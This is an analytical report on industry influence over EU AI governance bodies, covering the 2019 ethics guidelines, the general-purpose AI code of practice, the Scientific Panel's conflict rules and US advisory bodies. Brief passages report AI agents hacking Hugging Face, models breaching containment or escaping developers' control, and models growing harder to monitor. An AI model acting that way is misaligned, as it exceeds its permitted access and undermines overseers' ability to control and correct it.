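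Breton, the commissioner responsible, said the group needed companies of different types, sizes and sectors because its two tasks were so broad. That explains why it had many companies, but civil society also covers many fields, from consumer protection to disability rights, and got six seats. The Commission could have appointed one group for investment and another for ethics. By combining the tasks, it let companies with expertise in investment help set ethical limits.

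### How the red lines disappeared

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the group's few ethicists, worked on its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. His list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger writes in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry members, and others who wanted a positive vision of AI, then insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well. The guidelines that the Commission presented in April 2019 instead describe several "critical concerns".

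Metzinger had already told a European Parliament event that March that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and that their concrete recommendations lacked real normative substance (Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*). The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped him prepare text that the group did not use, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he was also disappointed.

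Both men were describing an argument they had lost, but the published text supports their main point, since the red lines are gone. It is less clear that industry alone was responsible. Companies did not have a majority, and Metzinger himself describes other members wanting a more positive document. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he also called the guidelines "the best and most substantial document we have on the planet" on the subject.

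The guidelines were voluntary, so a red line in them would not have been binding, though it might have put pressure on legislators. In its policy and investment recommendations, published less than three months later in June 2019, the same group did call for a ban on AI-enabled scoring of individuals on a mass scale. Its industry members evidently did not block every prohibition, although this one probably had little effect on most of them.

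The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is stricter than the guidelines on some of these practices and does not cover others.

| Use of AI | Ethics guidelines, 2019 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Acceptable only with a clear justification and fair, proportionate measures | Ban where scoring leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context |
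| Identifying people by their faces in public | A critical concern that calls for proportionate use | Ban on real-time use by police, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | A critical concern, with support for Parliament's efforts towards an international ban | No rule, because the Act exempts military uses |
| AI that people mistake for a human | People should always be able to find out | Duty to disclose, but no ban |
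| AI that people can no longer control | General requirement of human oversight | No ban, but duties to assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced models |

The Act also bans some practices that were not on Metzinger's list, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained four prohibitions, and Parliament pushed for most of the others. The lack of red lines in the guidelines therefore did not stop legislators from setting their own, though firmer guidelines might have led the Commission to propose more bans at the start.

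Metzinger made a different complaint in 2020, when he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the group, argued in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its White Paper on AI. If they were right, industry's success in softening the guidelines may have mattered less than it seemed to in 2019.

### How the drafters of the code worked

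The second process concerned general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many kinds of task. The AI Act places duties on the companies that develop them, with further duties for the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks". A code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

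Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. The European Commission's AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online plenary on 30 September 2024. Participants then joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336.

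Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission said in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that this was because the code was mainly addressed to them. It promised every plenary participant high-level minutes.

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this arrangement gave technology companies "structural advantages". Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on lobby papers and interviews with insiders. It lists 15 American companies among those invited to the provider workshops, nearly half the total. In the larger meetings, the other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions through an online tool and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19,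 a human rights organisation, said officials told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

Google had made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers did make up less than a tenth of the nearly 400 organisations taking part. But the chairs decided what went into the text, so private time with them gave more influence than a large share of the plenary.

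Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which offered providers special workshops in addition to the plenary.

A better defence is that providers have to run the safety tests, so they know most about whether the tests will work, and the chairs needed to question them in detail. This justifies technical sessions with providers but not secrecy about them. Insiders told the campaigners that participants never received the promised minutes. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't identify the speaker, so the Commission could have circulated minutes without names.

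The timetable may also have helped providers. In January 2025 the AI Office scheduled the providers' workshop for the week after the working groups met, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers could attend both, which let them answer other participants' arguments without those participants there to reply.

In the third draft, the chairs openly list the provider workshops alongside the working groups, surveys and meetings with national governments. They also note that they have no financial interests. Neither point resolves the complaint about unequal access, because such access could influence even drafters with no stake in the outcome.

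In June 2025 the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman about the independence of two consultants who supported the process, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Wavestone had won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising hundreds of submissions can affect what the drafters notice, but the campaigners documented business ties and did not show that any summary was slanted.

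Participants also had unequal time and staff. Civil society groups often had only one or two people to follow the whole process, and the deadlines were short. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found that its speed and technical demands kept people out.

Providers could also threaten not to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. The threat gave providers less leverage than companies had in the American facial-recognition talks, because a provider that rejects the EU code still has to obey the AI Act. But the Commission wanted signatures, and one civil society representative said the code would be "a joke" without them. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while other groups stayed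 because they feared the text would become weaker if they left.

### Two provisions through four versions

Readers can compare what companies asked for with what they got by looking at the code's successive versions. The rules on external evaluation changed in a different direction from the rules on discrimination.

| Version | External evaluation of the most advanced models | Large-scale discrimination |
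|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Independent expert testing before deployment | On the list of systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Easier for providers to exempt themselves than in the third draft | On the mandatory list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Required, with exemptions that included one based on in-house expertise | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | Required unless the model is comparably safe to another or the provider cannot find evaluators | Not one of the four named risks, but risks to fundamental rights still count |

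The first draft of the code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the third draft much weaker overall than the first, but welcomed changes since the second that made it harder for providers to avoid external assessment. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, objected that companies could still avoid it by relying on internal expertise or on assessments of "similarly safe" models. The two views are compatible, because a rule can become tighter and still have wide exemptions.

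Some technology industry bodies called the third draft's external assessments "burdensome", according to *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. One lobbying position was that the code should merely encourage external assessment, and only if the model posed additional risks and the provider lacked the expertise to assess them but could find a qualified assessor.

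The final code instead requires external evaluation unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the provider makes reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and fails, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These exemptions resemble two of the lobbyists' three conditions, but a provider can no longer avoid outside evaluators just by having its own experts. It must also give outside evaluators access to the model's internal workings and to versions with the fewest safeguards, which helps them find out what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

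This result went against providers' wishes even though some had unusually good access near the end of drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) reported in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and an exclusive look at the latest text. The rule might have been stricter still without those meetings. Companies may also have put more effort into other provisions. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance on external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". On copyright, the third draft replaced a duty to check outside datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

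Providers got more of what they wanted on the list of risks. The second draft divided risks into those that companies had to address and those they could consider, and it put large-scale illegal discrimination in the first group. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for it to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. Corporate Europe Observatory took the identical wording as proof that the two companies had coordinated, although both could have copied it from a trade association. The SEC's draft crowdfunding limits also changed in the direction that an interested group had requested, but in that case the SEC publicly credited its advisers.

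The chairs may have accepted a legal argument rather than given in to pressure. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a systemic risk must result from a model's most advanced capabilities. Discrimination does not fit that reading well because much simpler models can also discriminate. Members of the European Parliament protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

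The final code partly reversed that change. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. But providers must also look for systemic risks to fundamental rights and to society, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A provider therefore can't dismiss discrimination just because it isn't one of the four, but the provider makes the first judgement about whether its model poses such a risk.

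Using independent drafters has also made it harder to correct the text. A member of Parliament complained that the code seems to exempt providers, in some circumstances, from a duty in the AI Act to record how much energy their models use. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. In February 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to justify that position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026). If the Commission is right, officials can approve or reject the code but can't correct an individual provision that falls short of the law.

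### The Signatory Taskforce

Since the code came out, companies that signed it have kept a separate channel to the AI Office. They can join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which aims to make companies apply the code consistently. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

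Membership of the taskforce is optional, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*. The Commission publishes the members' names and the rules of procedure in a document called the Vademecum. Since members must be signatories, companies hold all the seats apart from the chair. This makes sense for a body that deals with implementing the code, but implementation questions can also involve how strict the code is.

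One such question came up at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. Some companies' safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let them go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor is releasing something unsafe. Providers have an interest in reading these clauses broadly, although a cautious company might want to stop rivals from using them. The AI Office told members that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Officials also explained how data on a model's use after release can supplement earlier tests, and went through providers' duty to inform copyright holders about the programs that collect training data from websites.

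CADE's summary covers the topics and the AI Office's views but not what any company argued, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether companies talked officials out of a stricter interpretation of the code. That gap has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The officials who discuss the code with companies now belong to an office that may later investigate them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

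The AI Office has left a fuller public record of its work on external evaluation. In July 2026 it asked experts from 19 organisations how to score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the providers they assess. It had selected the organisations through a public call, and in October it published a report responding to their questions and concerns, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Some of these experts may have had a stake in the outcome, because the code creates demand for evaluators and the scores could affect who gets the work.

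In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on giving outside evaluators long-term, employee-like access to a provider's models, systems and staff. The office also plans to draw on providers' views at the workshop. One question is when a provider may redact or delay what those evaluators publish.

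## The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum and Scientific Panel

The AI Act created two permanent advisory bodies. The Advisory Forum (Article 67) brings together companies, campaign groups and academics to advise on the whole Act. The Scientific Panel (Article 68) consists of independent experts who deal mainly with general-purpose AI models. Both were still deciding what to study in November 2026, so there is almost no advice yet to compare with the AI Office's decisions. But the rules already give the AI Office a good deal of control over both bodies, and they prohibit only some kinds of ties between Panel members and AI companies.

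The comparison below draws mainly on the European Commission's *Article 67*, which reproduces the law on the Forum, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how the Panel works. The table also includes the AI Board, which represents national governments.

| | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 174 appointed stakeholders and five permanent bodies | 60 experts in a personal capacity |
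| Main rule on membership | Balance between commercial and non-commercial interests | Independence from providers |
| Subject | The whole Act, including technical standards | Mainly general-purpose models |
| Who starts the work | The Commission or the AI Board requests opinions | The AI Office requests advice, and members can also act on their own initiative |
| Who chooses the chair | Members elect two co-chairs | The Commission appoints a chair after members recommend one |
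| Who controls the procedural rules | The Forum | Members vote on a text that the secretariat proposes and must agree to |
| Pay | None | Only for tasks that the AI Office requests |

### A late start

Applications for both bodies closed on 14 September 2025. The Commission had opened the Forum's call two months earlier, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025). It received more than 700 applications and announced the members on 1 June 2026, almost nine months after the deadline.

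In April 2026, 30 organisations and five researchers wrote to the head of the AI Office to complain that officials had not given them a clear timeline despite several requests. The signatories, listed in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, included Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and the European Disability Forum. They added that groups with uncertain funding need to know dates in advance to raise money and free up staff.

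Work on important questions went ahead without the Forum. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which coordinated the letter, lists examples in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), including guidelines on prohibited uses and high-risk systems, and the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that discussion of the Omnibus had been limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives.

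These accounts come from the campaigners, whose letter also welcomed the occasional consultations officials had held with public-interest groups. The delay also affected the Panel, which suggests slow administration more than an attempt to keep campaigners out. Even so, the delay probably hurt campaigners most, because a small disability group may have no other regular access to officials, while a large company with lobbyists in Brussels can reach them without a forum.

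Setting up the Forum earlier would probably not have changed the Omnibus, because the Forum can prepare a formal opinion only when the Commission or the AI Board requests one. Its meetings would at least have let campaigners hear what companies were asking for and reply.

The Forum first met on 19 June 2026, according to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026). It elected its co-chairs and adopted its own rules only at its second meeting, on 16 November. By then the AI Office had been enforcing the rules on general-purpose models for more than three months.

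### Counting the Forum's seats

ECNL counted 36 organisations registered as non-profits among the 174 appointed members, or 21 per cent, and described them as groups "focused on advancing rights and public interest". Non-profit status doesn't establish that, because trade associations, which promote their members' commercial interests, often have it too. According to Brejlová's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, the Forum includes DigitalEurope, the German industry federation BDI and the carmakers' association ACEA. Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the Czech AI association, said he would "unsurprisingly" represent its members. If the 36 include associations like these, public-interest groups have fewer than a fifth of the seats.

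The same figure may understate the number of non-commercial members. A public university may have no commercial stake in the Act, but it need not be registered as a non-profit. Article 67 requires balance between commercial and non-commercial interests without specifying each side's share. If balance means an even split, each side would hold 87 of the appointed seats, so the Forum would need at least 51 universities, research institutes or similar members on top of the 36.

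In its public descriptions of the Forum, the European Commission says only that members come from civil society, academia and industry, not how many come from each, and refers readers to its register of expert groups for the list. Anyone who counts seats from the register would need to check what each member does, since it once listed all eight members of the de Larosière group on financial supervision as academics, although several advised banks.

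It is also unclear how many votes a group of members needs to win or block a decision. The European Commission's account of the November meeting, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, reports that members adopted rules on decision-making but does not give a voting threshold. The figures below are therefore only illustrations, which assume that all 174 appointed members vote and that the 36 non-profits vote together.

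| Possible rule | Votes needed | Extra votes the 36 would need | Share of the other 138 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an opinion by simple majority | 88 | 52 | 38% |
| Block an opinion that needs two-thirds | 59 | 23 | 17% |

If the five permanent bodies also vote, the thresholds rise to 90 and 60. Under either rule, the non-profits would need allies, but far fewer to block an opinion than to pass one. If the Forum works by consensus, a single member could block a text. A right to attach a dissent, like the one at the EU's financial authorities, may matter more to a minority than these thresholds.

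The non-profits could find some of those allies among companies. Brejlová's list includes the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI, but also Bosch and Philips, which may want to build products on other companies' models. A manufacturer that is responsible for a finished product may welcome strict duties on the developer that supplied the model. Technology companies can also be at odds with each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, both have seats, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, according to news coverage summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

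The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes the Forum's advice as "independent technical expertise," which makes its members' interests harder to see. The law does require the Panel to be independent, but the Forum includes companies that the Act regulates. Article 67 also calls for a balance of interests in the Forum, which would make little sense if members had none. The Commission's finance groups caused similar confusion by presenting bankers as independent individuals.

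### Who decides what the Forum discusses

Article 67 lets the Forum give formal written advice "at the request of the Board or the Commission" and does not mention advice on the Forum's own initiative. By contrast, the stakeholder group at ESMA, the EU's securities authority, can give unsolicited advice and once prompted an investigation by proposing it. Forum members can raise a subject in a meeting, but officials can prevent it from becoming a formal opinion by not asking for one.

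The European Commission's earlier expert group on AI ethics worked under a similar constraint. The Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* state that the group acts at the request of the department that created it.

At the November meeting, the AI Office presented possible work streams on which it wanted advice. Members then split into smaller groups to discuss either AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, or AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. They also discussed the Forum's future work. The AI Office chose the two options, though both are important and a new body with 174 members needs somewhere to start. Members' control over the agenda will become clearer if they ask to advise on something officials would rather leave alone.

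Technical standards are an exception, because Articles 40 and 41 require the Commission to consult the Forum when it asks standards bodies to write a standard and when it drafts its own specifications, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains. This gives members a say in an easily overlooked part of the law, the standards that turn broad duties into specific tests and measurements.

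The three European standards bodies are permanent members of the Forum, so they will help advise the Commission on requests for standards that it then sends to them. They know best what a standard can achieve and how long it takes to write, but they also have an interest in the size and timing of the work. The other two permanent members, the Fundamental Rights Agency and the cybersecurity agency ENISA, have no such role in writing the standards.

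The choice of co-chairs gives non-commercial members more weight than the number of non-profits would suggest. Members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, to represent commercial ones. Lázaro Cabrera's organisation had signed the April letter about the delay. Neither co-chair comes from a large model developer. They will represent the Forum for two years, but they can't make the Commission request an opinion, and Article 67 doesn't require it to respond to one.

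Sub-groups will probably do most of the drafting, since 174 people are too many to write a text together. On the FCC's broadband committee, cities spent months trying to undo drafts from working groups where they had few seats or none. The Forum could avoid this by applying Article 67's balance rule to each sub-group. ECNL said in July that the make-up of working groups and the voting rules were still undecided.

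Small organisations may also struggle to fill the places they get. The Commission expects members to take an active part in meetings and sub-groups and to contribute in writing, but participation is unpaid, according to the construction research network ECTP's notice about the call. By contrast, non-profit members of the EU banking authority's stakeholder group have a legal right to adequate compensation.

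Large developers depend less on the Forum than campaign groups do, because developers that have signed the code of practice can also join the Signatory Taskforce. ECNL describes the Forum as the only formal body that gives civil society a mandated role in guiding how officials apply the Act.

### The Panel's power to send alerts

The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Those conditions include high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

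According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and ask for changes. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra safety and security duties.

On a panel of 60 members, an alert needs 31 votes. With the approval of 20 members, the rapporteur (the expert leading a task) can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. Three members can ask the chair for a hearing with outside stakeholders, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. These lower thresholds let a minority look for evidence even if it could not win a vote on an alert.

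The AI Office still decides what happens next. It has two weeks to assess an alert, starting when the alert is complete, and it can ask for more information. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the office to give the Panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but has no similar requirement for alerts. It also requires the Panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but does not expressly include alerts.

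The AI Office could therefore close an alert without the public learning that the Panel had sent one. Secrecy may be justified at first, since an alert might describe how to misuse a model. The Office could publish a short notice once that danger had passed. Outsiders could then see when the Office had gone against its advisers, as they could when the FDA approved the drug aducanumab after its advisers had voted in public.

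The AI Office and the rest of the Commission have other ways to steer the Panel. The office runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, and the Panel can't adopt procedural rules without the secretariat's agreement. The Commission normally appoints the rapporteur and two contributors for each task after consulting the chair. It pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so alerts they prepare on their own initiative are unpaid work. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission, and may find it hard to investigate a frontier model in their spare time.

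National governments limited the Commission's choice of members for the Scientific Panel. They had to approve the regulation that set up the Panel, and used that power to get national quotas, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Zenner advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the AI Act. The regulation requires at least four-fifths of the experts to come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of them. Each of these countries should have at least one expert if a suitable person applies.

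The published list has 49 members from these countries, one more than the minimum, and only Liechtenstein is missing. Zenner feared that quotas would crowd out specialists in the most advanced AI, a field in which a small country such as Malta may have few candidates. Quotas also make the Panel harder to stack, because the Commission could not fill it from a small circle of experts in two or three countries. But governments may have gained influence, since applicants could submit statements from national authorities vouching for their expertise.

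### The meeting of 9 October

The Panel first visibly contributed to enforcement after a special meeting on 9 October 2026, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, attended. Members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI.

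Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, one of the topics from October.

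This is modest evidence of influence. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information in August, before the special meeting, and the incidents had made headlines worldwide. Officials would surely have asked how many incidents there were without the Panel's help. The Panel may have improved the more technical questions, but the Commission has not identified which ones came from Panel members.

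The episode also shows why separating the two bodies is useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have seats on the Forum, where on 16 November the AI Office updated members on its enforcement work. Drafting questions for the two companies would have been awkward in a group that included their representatives.

At the Panel's next regular meeting, on 23 November, the AI Office presented its own priorities but also invited members to propose topics for future work. They discussed the scope of initial projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert. It will be hard to know how independent the Panel is in practice until it sends an alert that officials do not want.

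### Which ties the Panel's rules allow

Under the regulation, a Panel member may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during the two-year term. Members also may not have a contract with a provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Without that qualification, members could not even pay for a chatbot, since doing so involves a contract with a provider. But it also leaves officials to judge whether, say, a small consulting contract is harmless.

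The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) is worded more strictly. It rules out any employment or contractual relationship with a provider, both when experts apply and throughout their term, with no exception for harmless contracts. Read literally, it would exclude anyone who subscribes to a provider's chatbot, so officials presumably applied it flexibly.

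For other ties, the Commission relies on declarations of interests, which every applicant had to complete. The form covers current investments and some ties from the past five years. The table compares what the rules ban automatically with what applicants had to declare.

| Tie | Automatic ban? | Does the form ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current job with a provider | Yes | Yes |
| Current consulting contract with a provider | Yes, if it could affect independence | Yes |
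| Past job with a provider | No | Yes, if within five years |
| Research grant from a provider | Not expressly, though a personal grant may involve a contract | Yes, including grants to the expert's research institution |
| Shares in a provider | No | Yes, above €10,000 in one company or with at least 5% of its votes |
| Job with an organisation that providers pay to test models | Not expressly | It covers the job, but has no specific question about the employer's clients |
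| Close relative's job with a provider | No | Yes, if it could seem to undermine independence |

Officials need not accept a tie marked "no" in the second column. They can reject an applicant with a conflict of interest, or appoint the person but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Answering "yes" to a question on the form does not lead to automatic exclusion.

The rules require no waiting period between leaving an AI company and applying to the Panel. An engineer who left one on 13 September 2025 could have applied the next day, as long as no contract remained. The regulation also does not restrict members from joining a provider after their term ends, although they must keep what they have learned confidential. A member who hopes for such a job might be lenient with a prospective employer, and a declaration of past and present interests would not reveal that hope.

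Shares create a more direct conflict. An expert could keep a large holding in a company whose model the Panel was assessing, provided the expert declared it and officials either saw no conflict or thought restrictions would be enough. The FDA must publish its reasons for waiving a conflict, but the Commission has to publish only the declaration, not what officials decide about it. The public may therefore learn that a member owns shares but not whether the member had to stay out of a discussion.

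The declaration form also has no column for amounts, so a single lecture fee could look much like a year of well-paid consulting. The European Commission told applicants that it would publish their forms only while they served and would ask search engines not to list them. These measures protect the privacy of members and of relatives whose interests appear on the forms. They also mean that a researcher who wants to compare members' ties with the Panel's advice should save the forms before the first term ends in 2028.

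The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted a much stricter approach to conflicts of interest than the AI Act takes. Its letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), sent nine months before the call for experts opened, argued that AI companies had spent years buying influence in universities. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The Act requires the AI Office to manage and prevent potential conflicts.

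The council's best argument was that if an expert with a conflict of interest helps prepare a decision against a provider, the provider may be able to have it overturned in court for lack of impartiality. The letter cited a March 2024 judgment in a pharmaceuticals case as a precedent. The risk extends beyond experts who are friendly to industry, since a provider could also object to someone who works for a rival or has campaigned against it. The declaration form sensibly asks about public positions as well as money.

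The council was less convincing when it said the Commission would easily find enough impartial experts. In the same letter, it quoted Jonathan Kanter, a US official, as saying that in several fields "it is increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If that is true of AI, finding 60 neutral experts would be hard, especially with national quotas. The council could reply that European universities get more of their money from governments. It also suggested that experts with conflicts could sit on the Forum if the Commission ran short, which would keep their knowledge available without calling them independent.

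Zenner took nearly the opposite view. He argued that the best people in AI often have research grants from industry, or contracts to look for flaws in companies' models. He thought these ties need not be a problem if enough members have none and the Panel is impartial as a group. The FDA's experience partly supports both sides, since strict rules made some committees harder to fill but not all.

The Panel's overall impartiality offers little protection when only a few members do the work. A typical task goes to a rapporteur and two contributors, and only they can see confidential information that the Commission obtains from a provider for that task. Suppose 20 of the 60 members had a tie to a provider and officials picked three members at random. There would be a 71 per cent chance that at least one of the three had a tie, and a 26 per cent chance that at least two did. Officials do not pick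 at random, and the regulation requires them to consider conflicts when they assign work. That check on each task therefore matters more than the balance of the Panel as a whole.

Experts from organisations that test AI models pose the hardest problem. Zenner thought the Panel could not be effective without them, because they have experience of finding dangerous capabilities while working outside the leading companies. But these organisations may need providers to give them access to models, and may also earn fees from providers. Their staff then have a reason to stay on good terms with providers, even though providers do not employ them.

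They may also have an interest that conflicts with those of providers. The code of practice requires outside evaluation of many advanced models, so stricter advice from the Panel could bring testing organisations more work. The Panel's ban on ties to providers does not address this interest. The form covers jobs with any organisation that has an interest in the field, so it should at least reveal the employer's name. Adding a question about the employer's income from providers would let readers see both interests without the Panel losing its most experienced testers.

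## Advisory bodies around the US and UK AI safety institutes

The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its Forum and Panel, but the outside groups around the American and British AI safety institutes have mostly depended on decisions that officials could easily reverse. In 2025 the US government abolished a board that included the chief executives of leading AI companies, and it rewrote the aims of a research consortium with more than 290 members. A third body, which Congress created by statute, still existed in July 2026 but had no meetings scheduled.

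An AI safety institute tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to regulate it. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Its closest outside partner is a consortium that NIST runs. NIST's general advisory committee also hears about the centre's work. In a March 2026 presentation to the committee, NIST (2026) listed the centre's aims, including promoting wider adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China.

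The British institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an advisory board made up mainly of scientists and security officials. Ministers could change its name and focus without legislation. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-fuelled disinformation, according to Fortune (2025).

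The table compares the three American bodies. The shares are for the consortium's October 2026 list and for the first appointees to the other two bodies.

| | NIST consortium | Homeland Security AI board | National AI Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | NIST notice, 2023 | Executive decision, 2024 | Act of Congress, 2020 |
| Role | Joint research with NIST | Advice on AI in critical infrastructure | Advice to the president on AI policy |
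| Members counted | 190 | 22 | 27 |
| Companies' share | 52% | 59% | 44% |
| Share including trade associations | 59% | 59% | 48% |
| Latest position | Work due to resume in August 2026 | Abolished in March 2025 | No meetings scheduled in July 2026 |

### How organisations joined the consortium

NIST invited applications to its AI safety consortium in November 2023. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), required each organisation to send a letter describing the role it would play, its expertise, and the products or data it would bring. Accepted organisations signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. NIST had received more than 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

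NIST took complete applications in the order they arrived. This gave officials less room to choose organisations that agreed with them, but it did not balance competing interests. It also favoured organisations that could apply quickly and had something technical to offer. Members could contribute skills ranging from testing models for weaknesses to economic analysis, supply models, data or computing infrastructure, or host researchers. A large developer can do all of this, while a tenants' group worried about automated rent decisions would struggle to do much of it.

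In 2024 consortium members worked on synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (trying to make models misbehave), model security, and managing the risks of generative AI. They met in person for the first time that December. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes the results, which were a template companies could use to report voluntarily on how they manage risks, findings on how to test whether models help with chemical or biological attacks, and an assessment of safeguards against misuse.

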